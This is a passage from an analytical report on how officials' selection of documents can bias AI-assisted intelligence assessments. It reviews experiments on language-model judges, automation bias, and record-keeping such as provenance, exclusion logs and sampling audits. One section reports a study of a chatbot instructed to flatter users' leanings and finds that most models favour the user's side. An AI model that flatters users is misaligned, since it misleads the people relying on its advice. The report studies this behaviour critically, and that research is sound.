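It may not hold, however, because Kawada and Kellis tested single proposed answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and science, not collections of reports about an uncertain event. Their twelve models all came from open-weight families. A weight below 1 also measures something different from selection neglect, because it would pull a model too far towards the ministry's twelve reports even if the officials had drawn them at random.

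### Telling the model that its record is incomplete

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether it helps for a user to warn a model that a record has gaps. They used the numbered documents that define internet standards, which newer documents sometimes replace. A judge model had to check an answer that cited an old standard. It received the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new documents, with any explicit statement of the replacement removed, so it had to infer that the old standard was no longer in force.

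In some versions, the judge also received a line from an official-looking record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from that record at random, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". Similarly, at Minab, an outdated database entry contradicted recent images.

The first three columns of figures show how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught. The last three show false alarms, out of 48, on older standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

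| Judge | Caught: texts only | Caught: with incomplete record | Caught: record and warning | False alarms: texts only | False alarms: with incomplete record | False alarms: record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with the texts alone, and the judges did not comment on most of the errors. Even when the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true, the judges caught no more than 11 of the 24.

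When the judges were warned that the record might omit replacements, three of them recovered most of their lost catches, though the change for Claude was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The false alarms also returned. The record was right about every amended standard in the last three columns, so a judge that weighed it carefully against the texts would not have raised more alarms after the warning. Shah and colleagues therefore think the judges largely went back to relying on the texts alone.

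The answer options also mattered for one model. A later, exploratory run let the judges report that the record and the texts conflicted. Gemini used that option for 14 of the 24 errors, after passing nearly all of them without comment before. The other three judges used it three times or fewer.

Enke's on-screen reminder to think about hidden numbers had a similar effect on people. But Enke's participants could work out the average of the hidden numbers, and the judges had the newer document. Warning the ministry's system that officials had left out some reports would give it a reason for doubt but would not show which conclusion the missing reports supported.

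### How close these tests come to selection by an interested party

In each of these experiments, the researchers made the document set incomplete, mixed or one-sided, as the table shows. None of the experiments used documents that a person or institution had picked because they fitted an expected conclusion.

| Study | How the problem arose | What the model had to help it |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Deletion at random | The complete original |
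| Fox and colleagues | Removal of one chosen fact | The full transcript |
| Kim and colleagues | Removal of about half the sentences | Only its own knowledge |
| Triedman and Shmatikov | Choice of one side's published arguments | Only its own knowledge when the set was one-sided |
| Naphade | Choice of documents that opposed the model's first answer | Only its own knowledge when the set was one-sided |
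| Zhang and colleagues | Invented conflicts between sources | A description of each source and its history |
| Xu | Evidence that already conflicted | The evidence on both sides |
| Kawada and Kellis | Wrong answers inserted by design | The problem itself, which it could check |
| Shah and colleagues | Deletion at random from a record | Both documents |

The one-sided sets in Triedman and Shmatikov and in Naphade most resemble what the ministry's officials produced, but real selection would probably be harder to detect. An official could leave in some opposing evidence, as Jiang's fund manager leaves in some losses. The models were also best at noticing contradictions. Random deletion leaves some of these in place, but officials who sincerely discard what seems doubtful or irrelevant will tend to remove the reports that contradict the rest.

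These studies also do not measure how well a model corrects for a selection rule it knows. A direct test, following Enke's design, would give a model the twelve reports, tell it the rule officials used to choose them from sixty, and compare its estimate with the correct one.

### Staying within the documents or doubting them

Developers have a good reason to train or instruct a model to answer only from the documents it is given, because it then invents less. But this also makes the model less likely to use outside knowledge to question those documents. Suppose the ministry's system wrote, "This army usually exercises in the same valley in autumn, and none of these reports says whether it is doing so now." Nothing in the twelve reports supports the first half of that sentence, so a strict check for faithfulness would count it as an error, even though the sentence could be the most useful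 one in the assessment.

Checks for faithfulness can ignore omissions by design. One judge that Fox and colleagues tested, already in commercial use, had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help the judge find omissions. Telling it to report them raised detection from 13% to 26%, but it flagged 12% of complete notes under every version of the instructions.

Restricting a model to the supplied documents is easiest to justify when the documents are good. When Shah and colleagues gave their judges a correct record, three caught all 48 outdated citations and the fourth caught 47, and false alarms on amended standards fell to zero for three of the four. A model's outside knowledge can also be out of date, and it too reflects selection by governments and publishers, as Waight and colleagues showed in their work on state media. An analyst who must show where each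 claim came from, as the CIA's technology chief required in 2024, cannot cite something a model learned in training.

Models may fail to notice one-sided evidence because, when every report in a selected set agrees, only outside knowledge can give a reason to doubt them. A model allowed to use such knowledge could check for harvest leave or compare this autumn with previous ones.

Kawada and Kellis write that "universal deference inherits every source error", while universal resistance gives up the benefit of having sources. Their formula for a model's accuracy makes the trade-off concrete:

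*accuracy = r × (accuracy when the source is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when the source is wrong)*

Here *r* is the share of cases in which the source is right. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly with no documents. A deferential version answers 95% correctly when the documents point to the right answer and 20% when they point to the wrong one. A sceptical version answers 85% and 55% correctly in the same two cases.

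| Share of cases in which the documents point to the right answer | Deferential version | Sceptical version | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 82% | 70% |
| 78% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 70% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 70% |

Deferring to the documents gives better results when they are right more than about 78% of the time. When they are right only 60% of the time, the deferential version does worse than it would with no documents. A weaker model gains more from deferring because it has fewer correct answers of its own to give up. A model that answered only 30% of questions correctly unaided, but responded to documents as the deferential version does, would benefit from documents that were right just 14% of the time.

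Choosing one setting for each archive would not solve the problem, because the value of *r* changes with the question. The ministry's files may be excellent on the range of a tank but badly one-sided on whether the neighbour will attack, because officials have the strongest expectations about that question. It is therefore hard to tell from an archive's overall accuracy which questions most need a sceptical model.

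One compromise is to ask the system for two separate outputs. It first answers strictly from the documents, with citations. It then uses outside knowledge, labelled as such, to list what it would expect to see if the answer were wrong and which of those things the documents do not mention. Readers could then check the answer against its sources and still see the doubts about it. Xu's results are a reason to show that list to a person and not only to the model, since the models often wrote down the opposing evidence and then ruled against it.

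## How decision-makers treat the output

In the invented ministry, the minister who has to act on the assessment has already seen most of the twelve reports and expects an attack. The AI system's four pages reach the same conclusion, so they look like a second opinion.

The ministry's system analyzes material the ministry already has, much as a doctor might reread an old scan instead of ordering a new one. It may catch a wrong date or a bad inference, which is useful, but it can't add information that the material lacks. A minister who treats its conclusion as new evidence therefore counts the ministry's prior beliefs twice.

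### Why the answer can carry too much weight

Three features of the assessment could hide this from the minister. It cites a report for every claim, so a minister who looks up three claims and finds them all correct will reasonably trust the others, although the check can't show what the forty-eight missing reports contain. Its prose is fluent and confident, and it seems neutral. The minister knows which aides are hawks and can allow for that, but has no similar experience with the software, and the officials who chose its documents have not signed the assessment.

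The points above are arguments, but researchers have measured a similar effect called automation bias, which is over-reliance on a machine's advice. Some accounts blame it for the Minab strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Readers might similarly stop checking a system's citations if they always prove accurate, but that is an inference from other kinds of aid.

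Kahn and her co-authors ran an experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or under and had some university education, taken from a 2022 survey in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their answer. The instructions also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

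| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
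| Changed answer when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would give 50%. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. The researchers think military training may explain it but say they cannot prove that.

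They also conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice (algorithm aversion) than to accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, of which about four in nine, or roughly 524, should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, but random advice would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those with advice. The figures for wrong advice are more reliable because only a change of answer counts as accepting it.

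In the easier rounds, the cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, whereas the minister cannot look at the missing reports. More importantly, the experiment recorded automation bias only when someone changed a first answer to a wrong one. The output of the ministry's system matches what the minister already thinks. Someone who starts with a wrong answer and gets the same answer from a machine keeps it, so this design cannot detect the harm, which would be misplaced confidence.

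Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as better tested, while whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but a minister could read too much into it. If a ministry's system had passed every test of reasoning and citation, the ministry could truthfully describe it as extensively tested, and the minister might take that as assurance about the choice of documents too.

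### The case that AI reduces institutional bias

Much selection happens because people have little time to read. The ministry's officials forwarded only twelve reports partly because no minister would read all sixty, but a language model can read them all in minutes. Cooper (2024), a US Army intelligence officer, writes in *AI and Intelligence Analysis* that agencies collect so much material that some of it "falls on the floor" without any analyst examining it. AI could search that material, translate it and connect reports from different kinds of sources. If an answer is based on the whole file, the reader also doesn't have to work out how someone chose what to include.

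AI also makes dissent easier. Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence relied on what it called "the conception". Cooper describes this as the belief that Egypt and Syria would not attack until they had missiles that could threaten Israel's airfields and cities, and air defences that could cope with its air force. Analysts interpreted each new report in light of that belief, and the attack surprised them. An expert asked to argue against such a belief needs weeks of scarce time and may lose friends over it. A model can draft the best case for each explanation, whether an attack, an exercise or a bluff, in one afternoon.

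Career concerns can also bias a human analyst. Prendergast's analyst shaded the count of tanks after hearing what the minister believed. The ministry cannot threaten a model with a transfer to another department. And while a human analyst cannot forget the minister's view after hearing it, the ministry can start a new session in which the model has no information about that view.

A fair assessment compares the AI with the human staff it would assist or replace. The analysts who misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes also worked from incomplete files, and they had staked their reputations on the answer. A system with serious faults could still do better than they did.

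This is a good argument for giving a model the whole file, but it depends on the institution doing so. The ministry's officials left out many of the forty-eight reports because they doubted them, not because they were short of time. A model also can't read a report that an analyst was too frightened to write. Cooper adds that finished intelligence products contain biases of unknown size, and that feeding them to an AI system could spread skewed analysis in a cycle. If the twelve documents in the prompt all support the same conclusion, starting a new session doesn't fully conceal the minister's view.

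### What flattery did to decisions

The best experimental support for the optimists comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In its experiment, a flattering chatbot did not push users further in the direction they already leaned, though 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would.

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each worked through ten of thirty tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger or forecasting share prices. After reading each task, they said which way they were leaning. They then decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

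About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, compared with having no chat, using it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Part of this narrowing may be an artefact of three yes-or-no tasks, where choices can only move towards the middle. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty for those tasks instead, the narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

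With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the narrowing shrank to 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Flattery cancelled most of the benefit, but it did not leave people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped mainly by giving people information. Opinions converged more in conversations where it stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments. They suggest that people who are used to chatbots expect some flattery and discount it, which would explain why those who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. Commercial pressure does not seem to be making the flattery worse. All 102 other models favoured the user's side, but nearly three quarters did so less than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and there has been no upward trend since 2024. Participants also rated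 the more flattering version slightly less useful.

Each conversation in the experiment opened with a ready-made message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit the message and write what they liked afterwards, but they did not choose documents for the AI. The chatbot normally started with a fair account of the problem and could add facts and arguments from its training. The ministry's arrangement is nearly the reverse, because its system has a one-sided file and instructions to stay within it. The experiment is good evidence that flattery alone need not ruin advice, but it doesn't show that advice stays sound when the inputs are selected, because the facts that brought people closer together are the kind that selection removes.

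Decision-makers may also find it harder to correct for selection than for flattery. A regular user has seen a chatbot praise many ordinary ideas and can learn to ignore the praise. A minister rarely sees the reports that officials left out, and the slant may differ from one question to the next. Most of Enke's participants failed to correct for selection even when they knew the selection rule.

### The decision for war with Iran

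This report has so far dealt with decision-makers who receive too little unwelcome evidence, but President Trump received a good deal of it before the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes a meeting on 11 February at which Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued for a joint US-Israeli attack on Iran. He and his team said it could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks and lead to the fall of its government, and that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade passes. This was an advocate's selection of evidence. American intelligence analysts spent the night checking it and judged that the two countries could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple its forces, but that the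 hoped-for uprising and change of government were "detached from reality". The next day, CIA director John Ratcliffe called the regime-change scenarios "farcical" in front of Trump, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Trump that the Israelis habitually "oversell".

Caine then warned that a long campaign would drain American weapons stocks and that the strait would be very hard to secure. According to Ynetnews' *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, Trump called in Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, days before the attack and asked whether attacking was the right move. She warned that killing the supreme leader could produce a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons, that Iran would probably try to close the strait, and that it would strike American forces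 and allies.

Iran did close the strait and hit American bases. The dead leader's son, Mojtaba Khamenei, succeeded him. Trump had said the war would last six weeks at most, but by late August Khamenei's government had shown no sign of surrender. A White House spokeswoman said that Trump had devastated Iran's military and nuclear infrastructure and would never let it have a nuclear weapon.

Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, argues in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure* (2026) that the president's decision-making failed at each stage, not the agencies' analysis. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise finds that intelligence guided the strikes superbly but had little influence on the decision to launch them. The Carnegie Endowment puts more blame on the advisers. In its view, all of them except possibly Vice President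 JD Vance were unwilling to say anything but yes.

The newspaper accounts partly support Carnegie. They show that advisers supplied unwelcome facts but seldom made unwelcome recommendations. At the last meeting, on 26 February, Vance told Trump that the war was a bad idea but that he would support it, and nobody else opposed it outright. Caine listed the risks throughout without advising against the war. He might say that one part of the plan would be difficult and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs, and Trump seemed to think the second remark cancelled the first.

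Trump also had advice on the other side from senior aides, who told him that Iran was at its weakest in decades, and from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Caine, who said they would manage any problems that arose. Crosscheck's *The Oval Office Warnings Before the Iran War* (2026), from a small fact-checking site, rates the claim that Trump "ignored" warnings as misleading because he chose between competing views. The correction to the word "ignored" is fair, but the warnings did reach him.

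The choice of who attended was a kind of selection. The Irish Times reports that the White House kept Gabbard out of the final meeting, along with the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with any oil shock. An analysis published by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college notes that the administration had already made the intelligence director and the Joint Chiefs chairman occasional rather than regular members of the National Security Council. The energy secretary might have made the danger to fuel prices harder to dismiss. But Trump had already heard about the strait from several people, and according to Just Security, Ratcliffe testified that he spoke to the president several times a week and was "in the room" for every major decision on Iran.

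Trump responded to the warnings in different ways. He disputed the warning about the strait because he expected Iran to give in before it could close the waterway. His confidence seems to have come from Iran's weak response to American strikes in June 2025 and the easy capture of Venezuela's president in January. He gave these two recent successes more weight than the analysts' wider evidence, and this did not require anyone to filter documents. He did not dispute the analysis of regime change, but he said regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in killing Iran's leaders and destroying its forces. His decision did not depend on an uprising, so better intelligence about the chance of one could hardly have changed it.

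Both newspaper accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials who spoke after the war had begun, when people whose warnings had come true had more reason to talk than those whose assurances had proved wrong. Neither account describes AI as part of the deliberations. The case is therefore evidence about how leaders treat advice in general, and only indirectly about how they treat AI output.

### How much better inputs can achieve

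A hypothetical calculation shows the limit that the Iran case implies. Suppose that over many years the ministry plans 100 actions that would turn out to be mistakes. Its AI system warns against 40 of them when given selected reports, and would warn against 80 if given the full files. The full files would prevent 20 more mistakes if the minister heeded half of all warnings, but only four more if the minister heeded one in ten.

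Better inputs had more to add in the Iraq case than in the Iran case. In 2002 the agencies wrongly told policymakers that Iraq had the weapons they feared, so better inputs could have supplied a missing warning. It is unclear whether that warning would have stopped the war, given that one official wrote that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said. In 2026 policymakers had already received the main warnings. More documents might have made those warnings more precise, but the accounts give little reason to think that would have changed the decision.

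A warning can still help people other than the leader. RUSI argues that a government that really expected a wide Iranian response would have moved more missile defences to the Gulf beforehand, and might have attacked the Revolutionary Guard's small boats before Iran's conventional warships. Officers can make choices like these even after the leader has made the main decision, if the assessment reaches them and they have the authority to act on it.

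A former public servant who now runs intelligence for a large company proposes in The Cipher Brief changing the system that receives intelligence more than the intelligence itself. A named person would be responsible for turning each warning into preventive action, and leaders would rehearse doing so. This could help when everyone accepts a warning but nobody is responsible for acting on it, though it would help less when the head of government rejects the warning.

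Better inputs should therefore matter most to decision-makers who are undecided and willing to rely on the assessment. They are also the people a one-sided assessment can most easily mislead. A minister who has already chosen war may hardly read the four-page assessment, but may still show it to parliament as the finding of a neutral system. Undecided members would then be relying on twelve reports out of sixty, with even less chance than the minister of finding out how the officials chose them.

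## Recording where inputs came from and what was left out

Members of parliament who wanted to know how the officials chose the twelve reports would need a record made at the time. Many organisations already keep part of such a record, called provenance, which shows where an item came from, who handled it and what they changed. A common format for provenance is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published in 2013.

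PROV links entities (such as a photograph or a report), activities (such as translating or summarising) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). The ministry's record for one of its twelve reports might contain these statements, with PROV's relations in italics:

- The report on fuel depots *was generated by* an officer's work on 3 September.
- That work *used* a satellite photograph from 1 September.
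- The officer *acted on behalf of* the ministry's imagery branch.
- A database entry calling the depot "active" *was derived from* the report.

A program can follow these links in both directions. At Minab, such links would have let an officer list every target that depended on a photograph more than five years old. They could also have connected the analyst's 2019 concern to the target record it contradicted, where reviewers might have seen it.

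### What a signature proves

Anyone who can edit a report could also edit an unprotected provenance record. Signing standards make such changes visible. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2021, mainly to help people check where photographs and videos came from. In outline, it works like this:

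1. Software runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash.
2. The software puts the hash in a manifest, along with statements about who made the file, when, and from which earlier files.
3. The organisation responsible signs the manifest with a cryptographic key that only it holds.
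4. A recipient computes the hash again and checks the signature against the organisation's public certificate. The check fails if anyone has altered the file or the manifest.

The record can reveal tampering but can't prevent it, since anyone can still remove the manifest and pass on an unsigned file. A valid signature also doesn't show that the contents are true. The DIA did circulate Curveball's reports, so signed copies of all of them would have passed verification.

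Each signature covers a single file, so a reader can't tell from it whether other files were left out. The minister would see the same twelve valid signatures whether the officials had twelve reports or sixty. PROV can record that the assessment *used* twelve reports, but it has no standard term for "considered and left out". An organisation could add one, but somebody would still have to record the omissions.

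### A list of what was available and a log of searches

The simplest addition is a list of everything available before anyone chose the inputs. The ministry would write down a broad definition, such as every report on the neighbour's army since 1 August from any government department, and software would list every match. A narrow definition would defeat the purpose, because officials who consider harvest leave irrelevant would keep it off the list.

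Even the length of the list is useful, because a minister who reads "12 of 60 reports supplied" can ask about the other 48. Milgrom's buyer could assume the worst about hidden facts only because he knew how many there were.

A list of documents cannot include evidence an intelligence service decided not to gather, but it could include rejected proposals to gather it. With such a list, a reviewer could have found the CIA's refusal to obtain the specifications of the Medusa rocket.

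If software chooses the passages, the ministry also needs a search log that records the exact question, the versions of the corpus and the embedder, the user's permissions, the cut-off, and the scores of passages that fell below it. In the earlier example of ten passages, the log would list the harvest report in eighth place, with a cut-off of five. A reviewer could then run a neutral question against the same corpus and compare the results, provided the ministry had kept the old version of the embedder.

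### Reasons for leaving things out

An exclusion log records each item that was available but not supplied, with the reason. An entry could give the report's number, the person or software rule that excluded it, the date, and whether the report supports the claim. Someone who doesn't know which reports the officials supplied should judge whether each one supports the claim.

Written reasons make it possible to check for consistency. Suppose the officials left out an agent's report on harvest leave because "the source is unreliable", but passed on the same agent's report about fuel depots. The agent's reliability can't be the whole explanation. The officials may have had another good reason, such as that the agent saw the depots but only heard about the leave, and they can record it in the log.

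The obvious objection is secrecy, since a complete list of what a service knows about a foreign army, including the reports it distrusts, would be valuable to a spy. The service can reduce this risk by logging only report numbers and short reasons, and storing the reports elsewhere. But even a number can reveal that a secret source exists, so some entries would have to go in a separate log that very few people can open.

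American agencies have some experience with this kind of arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' list of directives includes guidance from 2009 on exempting information from discovery by other agencies, on a Sensitive Review Board, and on a process for resolving disputes about sharing. An agency could require an official who wants to keep an entry out of the main exclusion log to justify the omission to a similar board.

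The time this takes is a harder objection to answer politically. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying of new technology, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." Officials who want speed will not welcome another form. At one minute an entry, writing reasons for forty-eight reports takes less than an hour, but for 1,800 it takes thirty hours. Software can log its own searches with almost no extra work, so people would need to write individual reasons only for documents that someone had looked at and set aside.

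### Tracing reports to a common origin

Sixty reports may come from far fewer than sixty sources. PROV's *had primary source* relation links a report to the first-hand account it depends on. Using it would have given all of Curveball's reports the same source label.

The link can be a random code that means "the same person as in report 31", which is enough to count sources without naming anyone. An analyst who collects many reports under one code might still work out who the person is. A service could limit that risk by giving ordinary readers only the number of separate sources and keeping the codes in a restricted file.

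Source codes don't show that two reports came from the same agent when two services unknowingly use him and each gives him its own code. Only somebody who can see both services' source files could match the codes, and foreign services often refuse that access. When they do, the record should include a note that the reports may share an origin, so that nobody counts them as independent by default.

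### How medical reviewers fix the rules in advance

Medicine has well-developed versions of most of these records. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and combines their results. Reviewers first write a protocol that states the question, the databases they will search, the search terms and the rules for including a study. Many deposit it in a public register such as PROSPERO, which opened in 2011. They can still change the protocol but are expected to report and explain any changes.

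Two people usually screen the studies independently. The published review then includes a flow chart, following the PRISMA reporting guideline, that shows how many records the search found and how many dropped out at each stage. Reviewers normally give only a total for the many records they reject on title and summary, but they give reasons for the much smaller number they reject after seeking the full text. The ministry could limit its record-keeping in the same way.

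A protocol would help the ministry most if officials wrote it before seeing the reports. They would then have to decide whether reports on army leave were relevant without knowing whether those reports made an attack look more or less likely. A full systematic review often takes more than a year, which is too long for a warning of an attack within the month, but the officials could write a one-page protocol in an hour and let software do the search.

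Systematic reviews also share a weakness with the ministry, because reviewers can't find trials that nobody published. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues measured how this affected the published evidence on antidepressants. Drug companies had to register their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the FDA had a list of 74 trials and their results. It considered 38 of them (51%) positive. In the published literature, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. Of the trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, and journal articles presented another 11 as positive.

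A careful search of the journals would have missed those 22 trials. Turner and colleagues found them because an outside organisation had required the companies to list their trials before anyone knew the results. An intelligence service could similarly register its collection requests before the answers came in, and a reviewer could ask what happened to each one. The register still wouldn't show when an analyst noticed something unexpected and decided not to write it up.

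### Who keeps the records

Officials who control the exclusion log can rewrite it after a failure. One defence is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that changing or removing an old entry leaves a hash that doesn't match. But officials who hold the only copy could still change an old entry and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the most recent entries, without leaving a mismatch.

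The ministry can prevent this by sending the latest hash each day to a custodian who does not answer to the minister. The custodian can't practically read the entries from the hash, and doesn't need the secrets to detect tampering later. But to investigate what officials left out, the custodian or an auditor would eventually need access to the log and some of the documents.

The United States keeps most of this checking inside the executive branch. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), each agency evaluates its own analysis. An Analytic Ombuds hears complaints about bias and politicisation, but also heads a standards group within ODNI. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those won't keep the complaint confidential.

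The director of national intelligence, who oversees the ombuds, is a presidential appointee. In October 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he would lead broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. A custodian of exclusion logs should be further from policy than an official with both jobs, though nothing in that report suggests that Clayton has interfered with analysis.

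A parliamentary committee would be more independent of the minister, but its members have their own political aims, as Warner noted of the senators who requested the Iraq estimate. A better arrangement may be an auditor with security clearance and a fixed term, whom neither the minister nor the committee can dismiss alone. Fixed rules would determine when the minister and the committee could each see the log.

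Independence also protects the people named in an exclusion log, which shows who wrote unwelcome reports and who passed them on. A minister could use the log to look for disloyal analysts, and analysts who knew that might write even less.

The ignored warnings before the Minab strike suggest that logs would also go unread. To make that less likely, the ministry could print the main counts at the top of every assessment, since an on-screen reminder greatly reduced selection neglect in Enke's experiment. The auditor could also examine assessments at random. If the auditor picks one in twenty, a team that writes fifty a year has a 92% chance of having at least one examined.

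### Auditing 2,000 documents

The audit needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose the list of available items includes 2,000 relevant documents. Officials gave the AI system 200 of them, and 80% of those support the claim in the system's assessment. The auditor, not the officials, draws 100 of the other 1,800 at random and finds that 40 support the claim.

The supplied set contains 0.8 × 200 = 160 supporting documents. If 40% of the excluded ones also support the claim, there are about 0.4 × 1,800 = 720 more. The estimate for the whole collection is:

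*(160 + 720) ÷ 2,000 = 0.44, or 44%*

The auditor knows the 160 exactly, so the uncertainty comes only from the sample. The standard error of the sample's share is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) = 0.049. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% range of 30.4% to 49.6% for the excluded documents, or about 547 to 893 of them. Adding the 160 and dividing by 2,000 gives a range of about 35% to 53% for the whole collection. A sample of 400 with the same share would narrow this last range to about 40% to 48%.

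Even the top of the first range is far below the 80% support in the documents given to the AI system. If officials had drawn their 200 documents at random from a collection with 44% support, they would have supplied about 88 supporting documents, give or take 14. They supplied 160, so chance can't explain the difference.

The officials may have kept the most reliable documents, and those may favour the claim, so bias is not the only remaining explanation. The auditor can test this by grading the 100 sampled documents and a similar sample of the supplied ones for reliability, without knowing which set each came from. The 44% is a share of documents, not the probability that the claim is true. Twenty of the supporting documents might repeat one agent's story, and a single opposing photograph might be stronger evidence than all of them.

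Secrecy makes the audit less precise but doesn't prevent it. Suppose ten of the 100 sampled documents are too sensitive for the auditor to read, and 36 of the other 90 support the claim. The estimate for the whole collection is about 40% if none of the ten supports the claim and about 49% if all ten do. The auditor can report both figures, before allowing for sampling error, to show readers how much uncertainty the secrecy adds.

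Labelling 100 documents also takes only about 17 hours, at ten minutes each. A language model could label all 1,800 in far less time, but its mistakes would distort the estimate. Naphade's models labelled 76% of documents correctly. If a model with that accuracy made errors equally often in both directions, it would label about 45% of the excluded documents as supportive when the true figure was 40%. The auditor would still need to read a random sample to measure those errors and correct for them.

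The auditor has to sample from everything that met the original broad definition. If officials have already removed 3,000 documents as irrelevant and the auditor samples only from the rest, the audit provides no evidence about the 3,000.

### What American intelligence rules require

None of the published American directives on analysis, sourcing and AI requires a record of the documents an analyst or AI system left out, though some of their requirements come close. Directive 203 says that all relevant available information should inform analysis, that analysts should identify critical gaps, and that their products should acknowledge significant contrary information. An analyst who received only the ministry's twelve reports could try to follow all of these rules and still have no contrary report to acknowledge.

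ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote for each source that a judgement depends on, with enough detail for a reader to find the document. The note should cite the most original source available in a form suitable for analysis, which helps to expose copies. The directive also strongly encourages a statement of the sources' strengths and weaknesses, including which ones conflict.

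But the same directive tells analysts to avoid exhaustive source lists. They may add references for background, but not "solely to delineate the overall scope of analytic inquiry or research". ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) repeats the advice against exhaustive lists. The advice is sensible for a paper that a busy official has to read, and neither directive stops an agency from keeping a full list in a separate file. But because of this advice, an assessment's published sources will usually show what the analyst used and not what the analyst searched.

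In December 2024 ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. A month later it issued Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which requires agencies to maintain traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", audit their AI periodically, and list their models in a central registry. Where relevant, agencies must also design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. These measures would help a reviewer trace a sentence in an assessment to one of the twelve reports, but would not help the reviewer find the other forty-eight.

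On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". Directive 505 relies on NSM-25 for its impact assessments and minimum risk practices, so those parts have lost their original basis. The traceability requirement doesn't depend on NSM-25, and the directive cites several laws as its authority, so that requirement may well remain in force.

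The new memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" but also calls for rigorous testing and forbids the use of AI to embed ideological bias. It ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days, by early September. That policy, which does not appear to be public, could require exclusion logs, but the memorandum does not call for them.

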